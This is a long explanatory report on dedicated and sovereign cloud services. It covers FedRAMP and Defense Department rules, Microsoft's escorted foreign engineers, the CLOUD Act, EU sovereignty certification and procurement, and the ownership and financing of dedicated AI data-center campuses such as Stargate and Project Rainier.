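The exclusion has lasted almost five years. The entry on the November 2026 list is "AWS Outposts (Software)", certified at Classes C and D, the new names for Moderate and High. AWS describes the same exclusion and the same two routes in its FAQ for the smaller Outposts servers. Agencies can read the results of the earlier assessment through a document-sharing site, so an official who accepts the hardware risk doesn't have to repeat all of that work.

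The 2011 exemption was still in force when FedRAMP authorized Outposts. A federal agency with a rack in its own building, for its own use, could have argued that the rack was exempt as a private cloud on federal premises. But the rack depends on a parent region that also serves other customers. AWS sought an authorization and FedRAMP granted it, so both treated a single-customer rack on the customer's premises as part of a commercial cloud service. This is modest evidence, because AWS had commercial reasons to want the authorization whether or not every agency needed it.

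### The same rack in three places

Suppose an agency keeps inspection records for dams. The records are sensitive but unclassified, and they fit on one rack of servers.

If the rack is in one of AWS's US regions, the independent assessor examines the building, the hardware, AWS's staff and the software that divides the servers into virtual machines. The agency assesses its own records application, user accounts and settings. Reserving the whole rack for the agency would not change this division of work, because the assessor examines the service regardless of who else uses it.

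If AWS installs the rack in the agency's building as an Outpost, the assessment still covers AWS's software and the parent region. The agency becomes responsible for locks, fire protection, power supply and screening anyone who can reach the rack, and it has to choose one of the two routes for the hardware. The system also extends beyond the building, because Outposts racks send some metadata back to the region, including machine identifiers, monitoring figures and the names of storage areas. The agency relies on the region's certification for that metadata.

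If the agency buys the rack and has its own staff run a private cloud on it with a vendor's software, FedRAMP may not apply. The 2026 rules exclude software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's systems if the provider has no continuing share of the responsibility. The agency must then assess everything, from physical security to the control plane. It can hire a contractor to do the testing, but its own official must still sign the authorization.

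| Component | Rack in AWS's region | Outposts rack in the agency's building | Private cloud run by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and door locks | Independent assessor | Agency | Agency |
| Rack hardware | Independent assessor | Agency, by risk decision or type accreditation | Agency |
| Control plane and virtualization software | Independent assessor | Independent assessor | Agency |
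| People who operate the cloud | Independent assessor | Independent assessor for AWS's staff; agency for people with access to the room | Agency |
| Records application, accounts and settings | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Authorization to operate | Agency official | Agency official | Agency official |
| FedRAMP certification | Covers the service | Covers the software only | Not required |

Two changes could bring the private cloud back into FedRAMP's scope. If the agency let another agency run applications on it, the cloud would resemble the Department of Agriculture's platform. If the agency hired the vendor to operate the control plane, the two would share responsibility, and the agency would have to work through the four scope questions again.

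### The defense department's impact levels

The US Department of Defense adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The department's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), issues "provisional authorizations" for particular cloud services, not whole companies, as DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* notes. Each authorization has one of four impact levels (2, 4, 5 or 6), based on the sensitivity of the information.

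Customers can be separated logically, where they share physical machines and software keeps their work apart, or physically, where they use different machines.

| Impact level | Information | Separation from other customers | AWS regions that hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cleared for public release, plus some of low sensitivity | Can be in a region open to the public | US East, US West, GovCloud |
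| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive but not secret | Strong logical separation | GovCloud |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Logical among federal customers; physical from everyone else | GovCloud |
| 6 | Classified up to Secret | A separate region with no connection to the public internet, in AWS's case | Secret Region |

The list of regions comes from an AWS compliance page. The level 5 rule comes from a Microsoft summary, which explicitly includes state and local governments in "everyone else". The latest major revision of the guide kept the logical separation requirement for level 4, according to InfusionPoints, a security compliance firm.

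No level up to 5 requires a cloud with one customer. At level 5, the Navy can share servers with a civilian federal agency but not with the city of San Diego. Because the rule restricts which kinds of customers can share servers, level 5 is closer to NIST's community cloud than to its private cloud. GovCloud also admits companies and universities, so AWS presumably keeps level 5 work on separate machines inside the region.

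InfusionPoints reports that the defense department's guide used to let customers satisfy level 5 by reserving physically separate computing and storage inside a level 4 service, which is approved for less sensitive work, but that the revised version no longer allows this.

The level 5 rule is in tension with Young's policy, which discourages special government versions of commercial clouds. Agencies with defense data get a separate environment, and the providers pay to build and run it.

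Customers can also use dedicated equipment for classified work. In August 2023, AWS began offering Outposts racks that sit in customers' own facilities and connect to its Secret Region instead of an unclassified one (AWS, 2023).

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In addition to the separation rules for machines, the defense department restricts who may operate them. In 2025, reporters found that Microsoft had met that restriction in a way that surprised senior officials.

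In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The work involved data at levels 4 and 5, which the department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle. Microsoft therefore hired Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", to work on the engineers' behalf.

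When an engineer in China filed an online request to fix a problem, an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort entered them into the government's cloud. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. Its advertisement for the job, with pay starting at $18 an hour, listed a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as preferred.

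The weakness was the escorts' limited knowledge. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He said the damage would be limited, and that the arrangement at least provided "a recording and a witness". Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that an internal review process checked requests. ProPublica found no attack through the system, but noted that it would be hard to know whether one had occurred.

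Physical separation did not protect against this, because the servers could be in the United States, apart from every non-federal customer, while the instructions came from across the Pacific.

#### What the security plan disclosed

Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted on February 28, 2025. The 125-page plan had several paragraphs on "Escorted Access" about two thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote there that a screened operator accompanies "non-screened personnel", but did not mention that the unscreened people could be foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. China did not appear anywhere in the plan.

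Microsoft hired and paid the assessor, Kratos, as the rules allow. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened personnel could include foreign workers. It said its job was to determine "if security controls are documented accurately".

DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. When ProPublica first asked about digital escorts, DISA's spokesperson couldn't find anyone who knew about them. The agency later said it used them "in select unclassified environments", according to Fox News. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

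Critics blame the payment arrangement. One former GSA official compared it to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector, and a former Microsoft employee said the company had paid for the outcome it wanted. Kratos "vehemently" denied selling its services in this way and pointed to its accreditation by an independent body.

Payment is only part of the problem. Even an assessor with no conflict of interest would have started from Microsoft's description, which was accurate but omitted where the unscreened people were, so someone had to ask. The 2026 FedRAMP rules still leave it to the provider to define and document its service, so agencies remain exposed to similar omissions.

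#### The official response

Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that it would stop using China-based engineers to support the US military. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud contracts (The Japan Times, 2025). Cotton (2025), who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, had written to Hegseth that the escort arrangement "technically meets" the citizenship requirement, and if he was right, the rule itself needed to change.

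In August, the department sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security, according to ProPublica. It did not immediately rule out using foreign engineers. Hegseth's office said escorted foreigners who could only view the systems might be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending on their country of origin.

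The department tightened its security guide in September. ProPublica reported three main changes:

- only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems;
- escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to;
- providers must keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, with country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

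A later assessor can examine the logs as well as the provider's own account, and could compare the security plan with a month of records to see which countries the engineers came from.

Congress went further in the annual defense policy law, which President Trump signed in December 2025, but reports differ on whom the law bars. ProPublica reports that it bars anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the department's cloud systems, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) likewise refers to people physically located in certain nations. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* identifies the provision as section 1692 and describes a ban on citizens of those countries. That reading would bar a Chinese citizen working at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle but not an American engineer in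 Shanghai.

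## What makes a dedicated cloud sovereign

A hospital in Berlin can keep its patient records in Frankfurt, on a server that no other customer uses, and still depend on an American company. A US court could order that company to hand over the records, or the US government could forbid it from serving the hospital. Providers sell sovereign clouds as protection against both risks.

Calling a dedicated cloud sovereign is a claim about whose laws apply to its data and service and whose people can access them. Someone with access to the data can read or copy it, and someone with access to the service can interrupt it, alter it or withhold the updates it needs.

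The example of the hospital's records shows that neither data location nor exclusive use is enough to make a cloud sovereign. Exclusive use isn't necessary either. STACKIT, the cloud business of the German retail group Schwarz, sells shared services to many customers, but it has a stronger claim to sovereignty than an Oracle Dedicated Region serving a single European bank because it has no American parent.

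Official definitions are broader. The European Commission's research service defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to be strategically independent while staying open to global networks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU tech sovereignty package* finds no single regulatory definition in the laws the Commission proposed in June 2026. The narrower definition is easier to test, because a buyer can ask who owns the operator, where its staff work and what it needs from abroad.

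### The CLOUD Act and control over data

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

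Under the CLOUD Act, a cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not the data is in the United States. Storing the data in Europe therefore does not by itself remove this obligation.

Suppose an American company's German subsidiary runs a data center in Germany, and US prosecutors serve the parent with a warrant for a customer's files. The subsidiary holds the files, so the dispute is about whether the parent controls them. US courts have generally asked whether a company has the legal right to obtain records on demand, though some have asked only whether it has the practical ability. The parent would struggle to deny control if it appointed the subsidiary's managers and its engineers administered the subsidiary's systems. It would have a better argument if nobody outside Germany could log in and German law required the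 subsidiary's directors to refuse to hand over the files, but that argument is largely untested.

The CLOUD Act's test applies to data, not equipment. A ministry with an AWS Outposts rack in its building has custody of the machine, but AWS may still control data that it can reach over the network. If the ministry alone holds the encryption keys, AWS can hand over only unreadable files, and the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data.

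Prosecutors normally need a warrant to obtain the content of files and messages, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. Critics are therefore wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that the act gives the US government free access to foreign data. The act can also reach European companies. A French provider with a substantial business in the United States may be subject to US jurisdiction even without an American parent.

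European law can require a cloud provider to withhold data that a US warrant demands. Under the Data Act, cloud providers must take measures to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully obtaining non-personal data held in the EU. This duty also applies to a provider that builds a cloud for one European customer, because the act's lighter rules for custom-built services don't remove it.

Service interruption is a separate risk, unrelated to the CLOUD Act. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied stopping or suspending its services to the court. Even on Microsoft's account, the episode showed European governments that sanctions could affect software they used every day.

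### Three designs

#### A separate region with an American owner

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. The cloud is a separate partition with its own user accounts and billing. Staff in the EU operate it under German companies that AWS set up for the purpose. AWS says that the cloud can keep running if its links to the rest of the world fail, and that authorized staff in Europe have access to a copy of the source code. Oracle's EU Sovereign Cloud, which opened in 2023, has regions in Frankfurt and Madrid and also uses EU staff and EU legal entities.

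This design greatly reduces the number of people outside Europe who can access the data, so an engineer in Seattle can't copy a customer's files by accident or on a manager's informal request. It also removes dependence on a control plane in another country and keeps account records and other metadata in Europe.

But the American parent still owns the operator. In a sponsored article, an AWS executive divides sovereignty into data sovereignty, meaning residency and limits on operator access, and operational sovereignty, meaning resilience, independence and transparency (Help Net Security). Neither covers who owns the company. The parent can presumably replace the subsidiary's directors, so prosecutors could argue that it controls the data. Having the source code would help the European staff if the parent stopped supplying updates, but they would have to maintain a very large body of software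 without most of the people who wrote it.

#### A local company running licensed technology

S3NS, a venture of the French defense company Thales and Google Cloud, runs Google's cloud software in France. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own, runs Microsoft's cloud software there. In Germany, the software company SAP owns Delos, which offers Microsoft's cloud to public authorities.

A US warrant served on Google or Microsoft is much less likely to succeed when a local company runs the cloud, because that company holds the data, its own staff administer the systems, and the American supplier does not own enough of it to give it orders. Prosecutors would have to argue that the license or a technical connection gives the supplier control.

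The local company still needs the supplier's updates. If the US government banned exports to S3NS, its cloud would gradually become less secure without them. An update could also introduce a hidden function, so the local company has to inspect code it did not write. In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reduce the risk of losing updates by promising to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use it if necessary.

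#### Disconnected equipment

A disconnected cloud, such as Google's air-gapped product, cuts off the supplier's remote access. If the customer or a local partner runs it, the American supplier has no data to produce in response to a US warrant. Google may still have access to the data if its own engineers run the cloud.

This is the strongest protection against both a foreign warrant and a sudden interruption, although the supplier can still withhold updates and licenses.

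| Design | Risk it removes or reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate region with an American owner | Routine access from abroad; failure of a foreign control plane | Orders to the parent company; loss of updates |
| Local company with licensed technology | Ownership by an American parent; direct orders from it to staff | Loss of updates and licenses; hidden functions in updates |
| Disconnected equipment run locally | Remote access and remote shutdown | Loss of updates, licenses and spare parts |

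All three designs depend heavily on processors designed by American companies and made outside Europe. A chip already in a rack would keep working after an export ban, but the operator could not replace it or expand.

### France's SecNumCloud rules

ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, grants a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its security requirements. In March 2022 ANSSI added protections against non-European law. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold no more than 24 percent of its capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 percent. They may not hold a veto or appoint most of the board.

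If a qualified provider relies on a non-EU company's technology, that company must have no technical means of obtaining the customer's data, and the provider must be able to operate independently.

S3NS obtained ANSSI's qualification in December 2025, so a provider can qualify while running American software. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud can't qualify, however well AWS isolates it, because its American parent owns far more than the 24 percent allowed. The French providers OVHcloud, Outscale and Cloud Temple also hold the qualification for some of their services. Bleu entered the process in 2025 and aimed to finish in the first half of 2026. Buyers can check whether it has qualified in the list of qualified services that ANSSI publishes.

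The qualification matters commercially because a 2024 French law requires state bodies to protect their most sensitive data from non-EU authorities when they use a commercial cloud. Like FedRAMP's certification, the qualification applies to particular services, so a buyer has to check the product as well as the company.

### The dispute over EU certification

The EU has been trying to create a single cybersecurity certificate for cloud services since 2019. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, published a draft scheme in December 2020. Later drafts borrowed from the French model and, at the highest level, required providers to be headquartered in the EU and free of non-EU control.

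France led the governments in favor of the ownership requirements. The Netherlands, Ireland and several Nordic and Baltic countries were among those that objected, partly because they did not want to lose access to American providers. A draft from March 2024 dropped the requirements and would have had providers disclose which laws applied to them. Eighteen European companies, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus, protested. They argued that without the requirements, foreign governments could gain access to Europeans' data.

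Both sides had a reasonable point about what a certificate should measure. An American-owned cloud can have better defenses against criminals than a small European one, so a security rating that depends on ownership may mislead a buyer worried mainly about hackers. But a foreign government with a valid court order can obtain data without hacking, and no ordinary security test would reveal that risk.

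The EU still had no such certificate in June 2026, when the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The proposal refers to a scheme "to be established" and relies on national certificates until that scheme exists. It also treats a provider's cybersecurity certificate and its ownership as separate requirements, which avoids part of the old dispute.

### The Commission's framework and its first tender

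The European Commission set its own criteria for buying sovereign cloud services for EU institutions instead of waiting for the certificate. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) assigns bidders a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) on each of eight objectives: strategy, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security and environmental sustainability. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects any bid that falls below it on any objective.

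The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* defines five levels:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under non-EU law;
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce;
- SEAL-2: EU law applies, but non-EU companies keep indirect control;
- SEAL-3: non-EU companies have only marginal control;
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

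A service's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. A service at SEAL-4 on seven objectives and SEAL-1 on law is therefore SEAL-1 overall. The Commission also calculates a numerical score, but uses it only to compare bids that have met the minimum.

EuroStack (2025), a campaign for European digital infrastructure, argued that European jurisdiction should be a precondition for bids, checked before other features are compared. The lowest-level rule already makes jurisdiction a precondition to some extent. The more serious objection is that the minimum can be low. At SEAL-2, the guidance accepts isolation through "separate entities", which sounds a lot like an American company's European subsidiary. Providers do not have to guarantee that non-EU law does not apply until SEAL-3.

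The European Commission required at least SEAL-2 and awarded four contracts in April 2026, worth up to €180 million over six years, according to its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). STACKIT, the French provider Scaleway and a group led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom reached SEAL-3, while a group led by the Belgian telecom company Proximus reached SEAL-2. The Proximus group includes S3NS and Clarence, the Luxembourg venture behind the air-gapped Google cloud that Telindus operates.

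S3NS passed France's ownership test, while the bid that relied on it received a lower grade from the Commission than the others. These results are compatible because ANSSI's ownership rules cover who controls the operator, while the Commission also grades dependence on foreign technology. Under the guidance, a SEAL-2 service keeps running if it loses access to the underlying technology, but no longer receives updates or security patches. The Commission's announcement does not give the bid's level on each objective, so technology may not be the only reason for the grade.

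The Commission concluded that non-European technology can meet the minimum if it operates within a strict framework. webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026) describes this as choosing European governance rather than European infrastructure. It also reports that Google had 14 meetings with the Commission before the award, against eight for OVHcloud. The count shows Google's interest in the tender, but not that the meetings changed the criteria.

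The grades depend heavily on what bidders disclose. The Commission's guidance describes 43 questions, 19 of which apply separately to every technical layer, such as storage and networking. The Commission acknowledges that checking bidders' declarations took considerable effort and wants to standardize the evidence. It also says SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because of Europe's dependence on foreign chips and hardware.

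### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's tender covered only the EU's own institutions and was worth at most €30 million a year on average. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on June 3, 2026, would apply a similar approach to public bodies across the EU. Its four "Union assurance levels" resemble the SEAL levels but are separate from them.

| Union level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Verification |
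|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with a guarantee about foreign vulnerability-reporting laws | Outsourced support outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Provider's self-assessment |
| 2 | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | In the EU; citizenship if the buyer requires it | Independent audit |
| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission makes an exception for the country | EU citizens | Independent audit |
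| 4 | Barred | EU citizens | Independent audit |

The level 1 guarantee concerns countries that make companies report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. At level 4, the provider must also show that no foreign company has effective control over its software's development.

Nearly every public body would have to use at least level 1, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Governments would assess which activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defense, policing and energy, and assign them to levels 2, 3 or 4. If an assessment required a public body to change provider, it would have at most 12 months to move. Public bodies could depart from the rules if no suitable recognized service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had failed, or if compliance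 would be disproportionately expensive.

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes this as a risk-based system that does not exclude non-EU providers outright. An American-owned sovereign region could meet level 1 fairly easily. For level 2, it would have to show that a foreign government can't obtain customer data, which is difficult for a company subject to CLOUD Act warrants. Encryption keys held only by the customer might satisfy an auditor that stored files are protected, but this would be harder to show for data the cloud is processing.

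S3NS, Bleu and Delos have a better chance of reaching level 3, where most foreign-controlled providers fail. But auditors would also look for influence through commercial links, so a company that cannot function for long without a Google or Microsoft license might not pass. All three seem unable to reach level 4, because their American suppliers decide how the software develops. The same problem affects a disconnected cloud that runs American software.

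The proposal excludes hardware from all four levels, so a provider could reach level 4 with imported processors, but not SEAL-4.

#### "Exclusive use" in the proposal

The procurement rules cover public bodies that buy cloud services "for their exclusive use", according to the text that the Council of the EU circulated. The Commission probably did not mean to limit the rules to dedicated clouds, because it wants level 1 to be a baseline across the public sector, and most public bodies use shared services. The phrase more likely means that the body buys the service for its own needs and not for resale. A definition would rule out the literal reading, which could limit the rules to dedicated clouds.

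Ownership of the machines matters elsewhere in the proposal. The Commission wants to set up a federation for public bodies to share cloud capacity, but a body may share only services it provides itself on hardware it owns, directly or through an entity it controls. A ministry with an Oracle Dedicated Region could not share its spare capacity this way, because Oracle owns the equipment.

#### Where the proposal stands

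The act was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service updated its briefing on November 18, 2026. Parliament and the Council must agree on the text, and Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main disputes. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported a week earlier that members of Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies.

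### Whether the label is marketing

The Commission has made a similar criticism. It wrote in the introduction to its proposal that providers' tailored sovereign versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign law can still apply and the service can still be disrupted. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Why sovereign cloud is a marketing fix, not an architectural one* argues that such "wrappers" do not protect against physical and legal risks, and that buyers need mathematically enforced protections spread over several jurisdictions.

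A Microsoft executive supplied some of the best evidence for this view. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened.

Other critics think the proposed act would make the label official without fixing the problem. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion write that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers. They estimate that about 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, and they worry that the levels would limit what public buyers may demand. They also want the act to cover hardware. Researchers at the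 University of Amsterdam, where Irion works, made similar criticisms in *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026).

Providers answer that sovereignty has no single definition and that customers need different degrees of it. AWS points to its controls on operator access and to its record. In 2025 it said it had not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. That record is relevant to how often such disclosure happens, but it will be less reassuring to a customer that fears a future crisis. Customer-held encryption keys are a stronger answer because they depend less on the company's promises. Microsoft also lets a trusted third party hold the keys, according to Singal.

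The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, also objects to the proposed remedy (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The association has a commercial interest, but ownership rules do exclude some providers whatever their technical safeguards. A European buyer could end up with a less capable service to avoid a warrant that might never be issued.

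The criticism that "sovereign" is just marketing is fairest when a provider presents data residency and local staff as if they determined which law applies. It is less fair to S3NS, whose owners gave up American control of the operator to meet a published test. A buyer should still ask how long S3NS could run the service safely without updates from Google.

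## Dedicated AI campuses put to the same questions

In December 2025 AWS began selling AWS AI Factories, a dedicated cloud for AI work. The customer supplies a data center and electricity, and AWS installs and manages AI processors, networking, storage and software there. Amazon compares the product to "a private AWS Region". AI Factories is the closest link between the older cloud products and the dedicated AI campus, a large data-center site whose computing capacity is committed to one AI developer.

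### AWS AI Factories

An AI Factory resembles a Dedicated Local Zone filled with AI chips. AWS reserves each one for a single customer or a "designated trusted community" (AWS, 2025), so several organizations can share it. AWS did not say in its announcement who owns the machines, but it keeps ownership of Outposts racks and probably does the same here.

Customers can build their own models or rent finished ones. On its product page, AWS offers Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models, running entirely inside the customer's data center. It also says its hardware and firmware prevent anyone, including AWS, from accessing a customer's workloads. If so, AWS would still have metadata about the work but not its content.

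AWS names three AI Factory customers. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and Forlex, a Brazilian legal software firm, both mention rules about where data can go. The third is Humain, a Saudi AI company. AWS was already building Humain's AI Factory, which the two companies call an "AI Zone", when it announced the product. The site is in a data center that Humain built for the purpose and will have up to 150,000 AI chips, about as many as three of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Texas campus.

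Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the Saudi site will serve local and global demand for computing, so Humain apparently plans to sell the capacity to others. AWS would have one customer, but many organizations could use the machines, much as many agencies used the cloud that the CIA ordered in 2013.

AWS also advertises AI Factories for training frontier models, the most advanced ones, but none of the three named customers is a leading developer of such models. Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have instead mostly obtained dedicated capacity at sites where someone else supplies both the building and the machines.

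### Stargate in Abilene, Texas

Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build AI data centers. In April, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks such sites through satellite images and company filings, found active development at seven US locations (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). All seven are for OpenAI's work. Oracle is to own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two.

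The most advanced site is in Abilene, where the infrastructure company Crusoe built eight buildings. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of them to the customer, with 618 megawatts of computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the last two were probably running by November 1, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts. That date is estimated from how long an earlier building took. The often-quoted 1.2 gigawatts for the site also includes cooling and lighting.

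Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Ownership of the land and buildings is less clear. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Crusoe, Lancium, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as partners in the project, alongside OpenAI and Oracle, but does not show which of them owns what. Presumably, Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle maintains the machines.

The contract between Oracle and OpenAI is not public. *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations*, from the newsletter The Pulse by 42neurons and so a weak source, puts it at more than $300 billion over five years for about 5.5 gigawatts across several sites. OpenAI would then pay Oracle at least $60 billion a year once all the capacity was available. Nobody has published a separate price for Abilene.

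OpenAI appears to have all eight buildings. It had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft made a deal with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Whether one customer has the whole campus therefore depends on whether the campus includes the adjacent site. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a group of nearby buildings with the same hardware owner "or facility operator". If Crusoe runs both sites, they could count as one data center with two customers, even though OpenAI shares none of its machines.

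### Project Rainier in Indiana

Project Rainier is a set of AWS computing clusters for Anthropic. The main site is a 1,200-acre campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) called it fully operational in October 2025, but AWS had finished only part of what it planned. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that seven buildings were running that month and 18 by October 2026. Computing equipment in those 18 buildings can draw 1,037 megawatts. Another 14 buildings would raise that to 1,925 megawatts in early 2028.

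New Carlisle has the simplest division of roles of any large campus. Amazon designed and owns the chips, and Anthropic uses them. AWS runs the site and presumably owns the land and buildings. The arrangement could be an ordinary cloud contract on a huge scale, which would make the campus much like a cloud region filled by one customer.

The evidence that Anthropic has all of it comes from outsiders. *Computer architecture* (Sloan, 2025) quotes analysts who described three AWS campuses as built for the "sole purpose" of meeting Anthropic's training needs. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user at New Carlisle, but marks its use of a second site in Canton, Mississippi, which probably belongs to the project, as speculative (Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*). Satellite images can show cooling units and generators but not customers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis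 of a building may not show who uses it and how much (TechSpot).

AWS and Anthropic have not published the contract length, price or exclusivity terms for New Carlisle. AWS sells its Trainium chips to other customers, so it could probably reassign any that Anthropic did not need, unless the contract forbids it.

Amazon has also invested in its customer, Anthropic. It had put $8 billion into the company by the time Sherwood News described the Indiana project.

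### Fluidstack's sites for Anthropic

In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program with Fluidstack, a much smaller cloud company, to build data centers in Texas and New York, and later elsewhere. Both companies described the sites as "custom built for Anthropic". Cloud companies such as AWS own nearly everything on their campuses, but ownership of these sites is split among a chain of companies.

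Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the fullest account:

1. A developer with a suitable site and power connection sets up a project company, which borrows money, builds the data center and owns it.
2. Fluidstack leases the finished building from the project company.
3. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for deployment and operating services.
4. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, borrows money to buy the computing racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

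The racks contain TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps make. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of them. According to Broadcom (2026), installation was to start at Fluidstack's sites in mid-2026.

Epoch AI identifies five sites with financing in place:

| Site | Developer | Power for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
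| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

#### Lake Mariner

Lake Mariner, at a former coal plant in western New York, belongs to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now rents most of its capacity to AI companies. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. It is worth $6.7 billion for the first ten years and $16 billion if Fluidstack uses both options, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf.

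Fluidstack shares the campus with Core42, part of the Emirati technology group G42. TeraWulf has leased 60 megawatts there to Core42. When all the buildings are finished, Fluidstack will have about 86 percent of the capacity and Core42 the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Core42 was the larger tenant, with 60 of the 102 megawatts then earning rent.

Anthropic's presence at Lake Mariner is also an inference. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* calls Anthropic the "likely" user, based on reports about the chips and Anthropic's announcement of a New York site. TeraWulf's published list of tenants includes Fluidstack but not Anthropic. Cooley, a law firm that advised Fluidstack on the Abernathy site, describes that site's user only as a "global hyperscale AI platform" that develops foundation models (Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025)).

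*What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Fluidstack began paying for the first building on July 13. By early November, two of the four halls in the second building had working equipment but were not yet earning rent. TeraWulf expects to finish the third building by the end of March 2027.

#### Who pays if Anthropic or Fluidstack can't

Lenders worried that young companies might not be able to keep paying for five or ten years, so larger companies agreed to cover part of any losses. Google backs $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at Lake Mariner. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the project's debt. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14 percent of TeraWulf. Google also owns shares in Anthropic.

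Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt on the racks. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and then covers what the lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Investors charged 8.5 percent interest on the remaining $4.5 billion, which lacks this protection, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest part that Broadcom supports.

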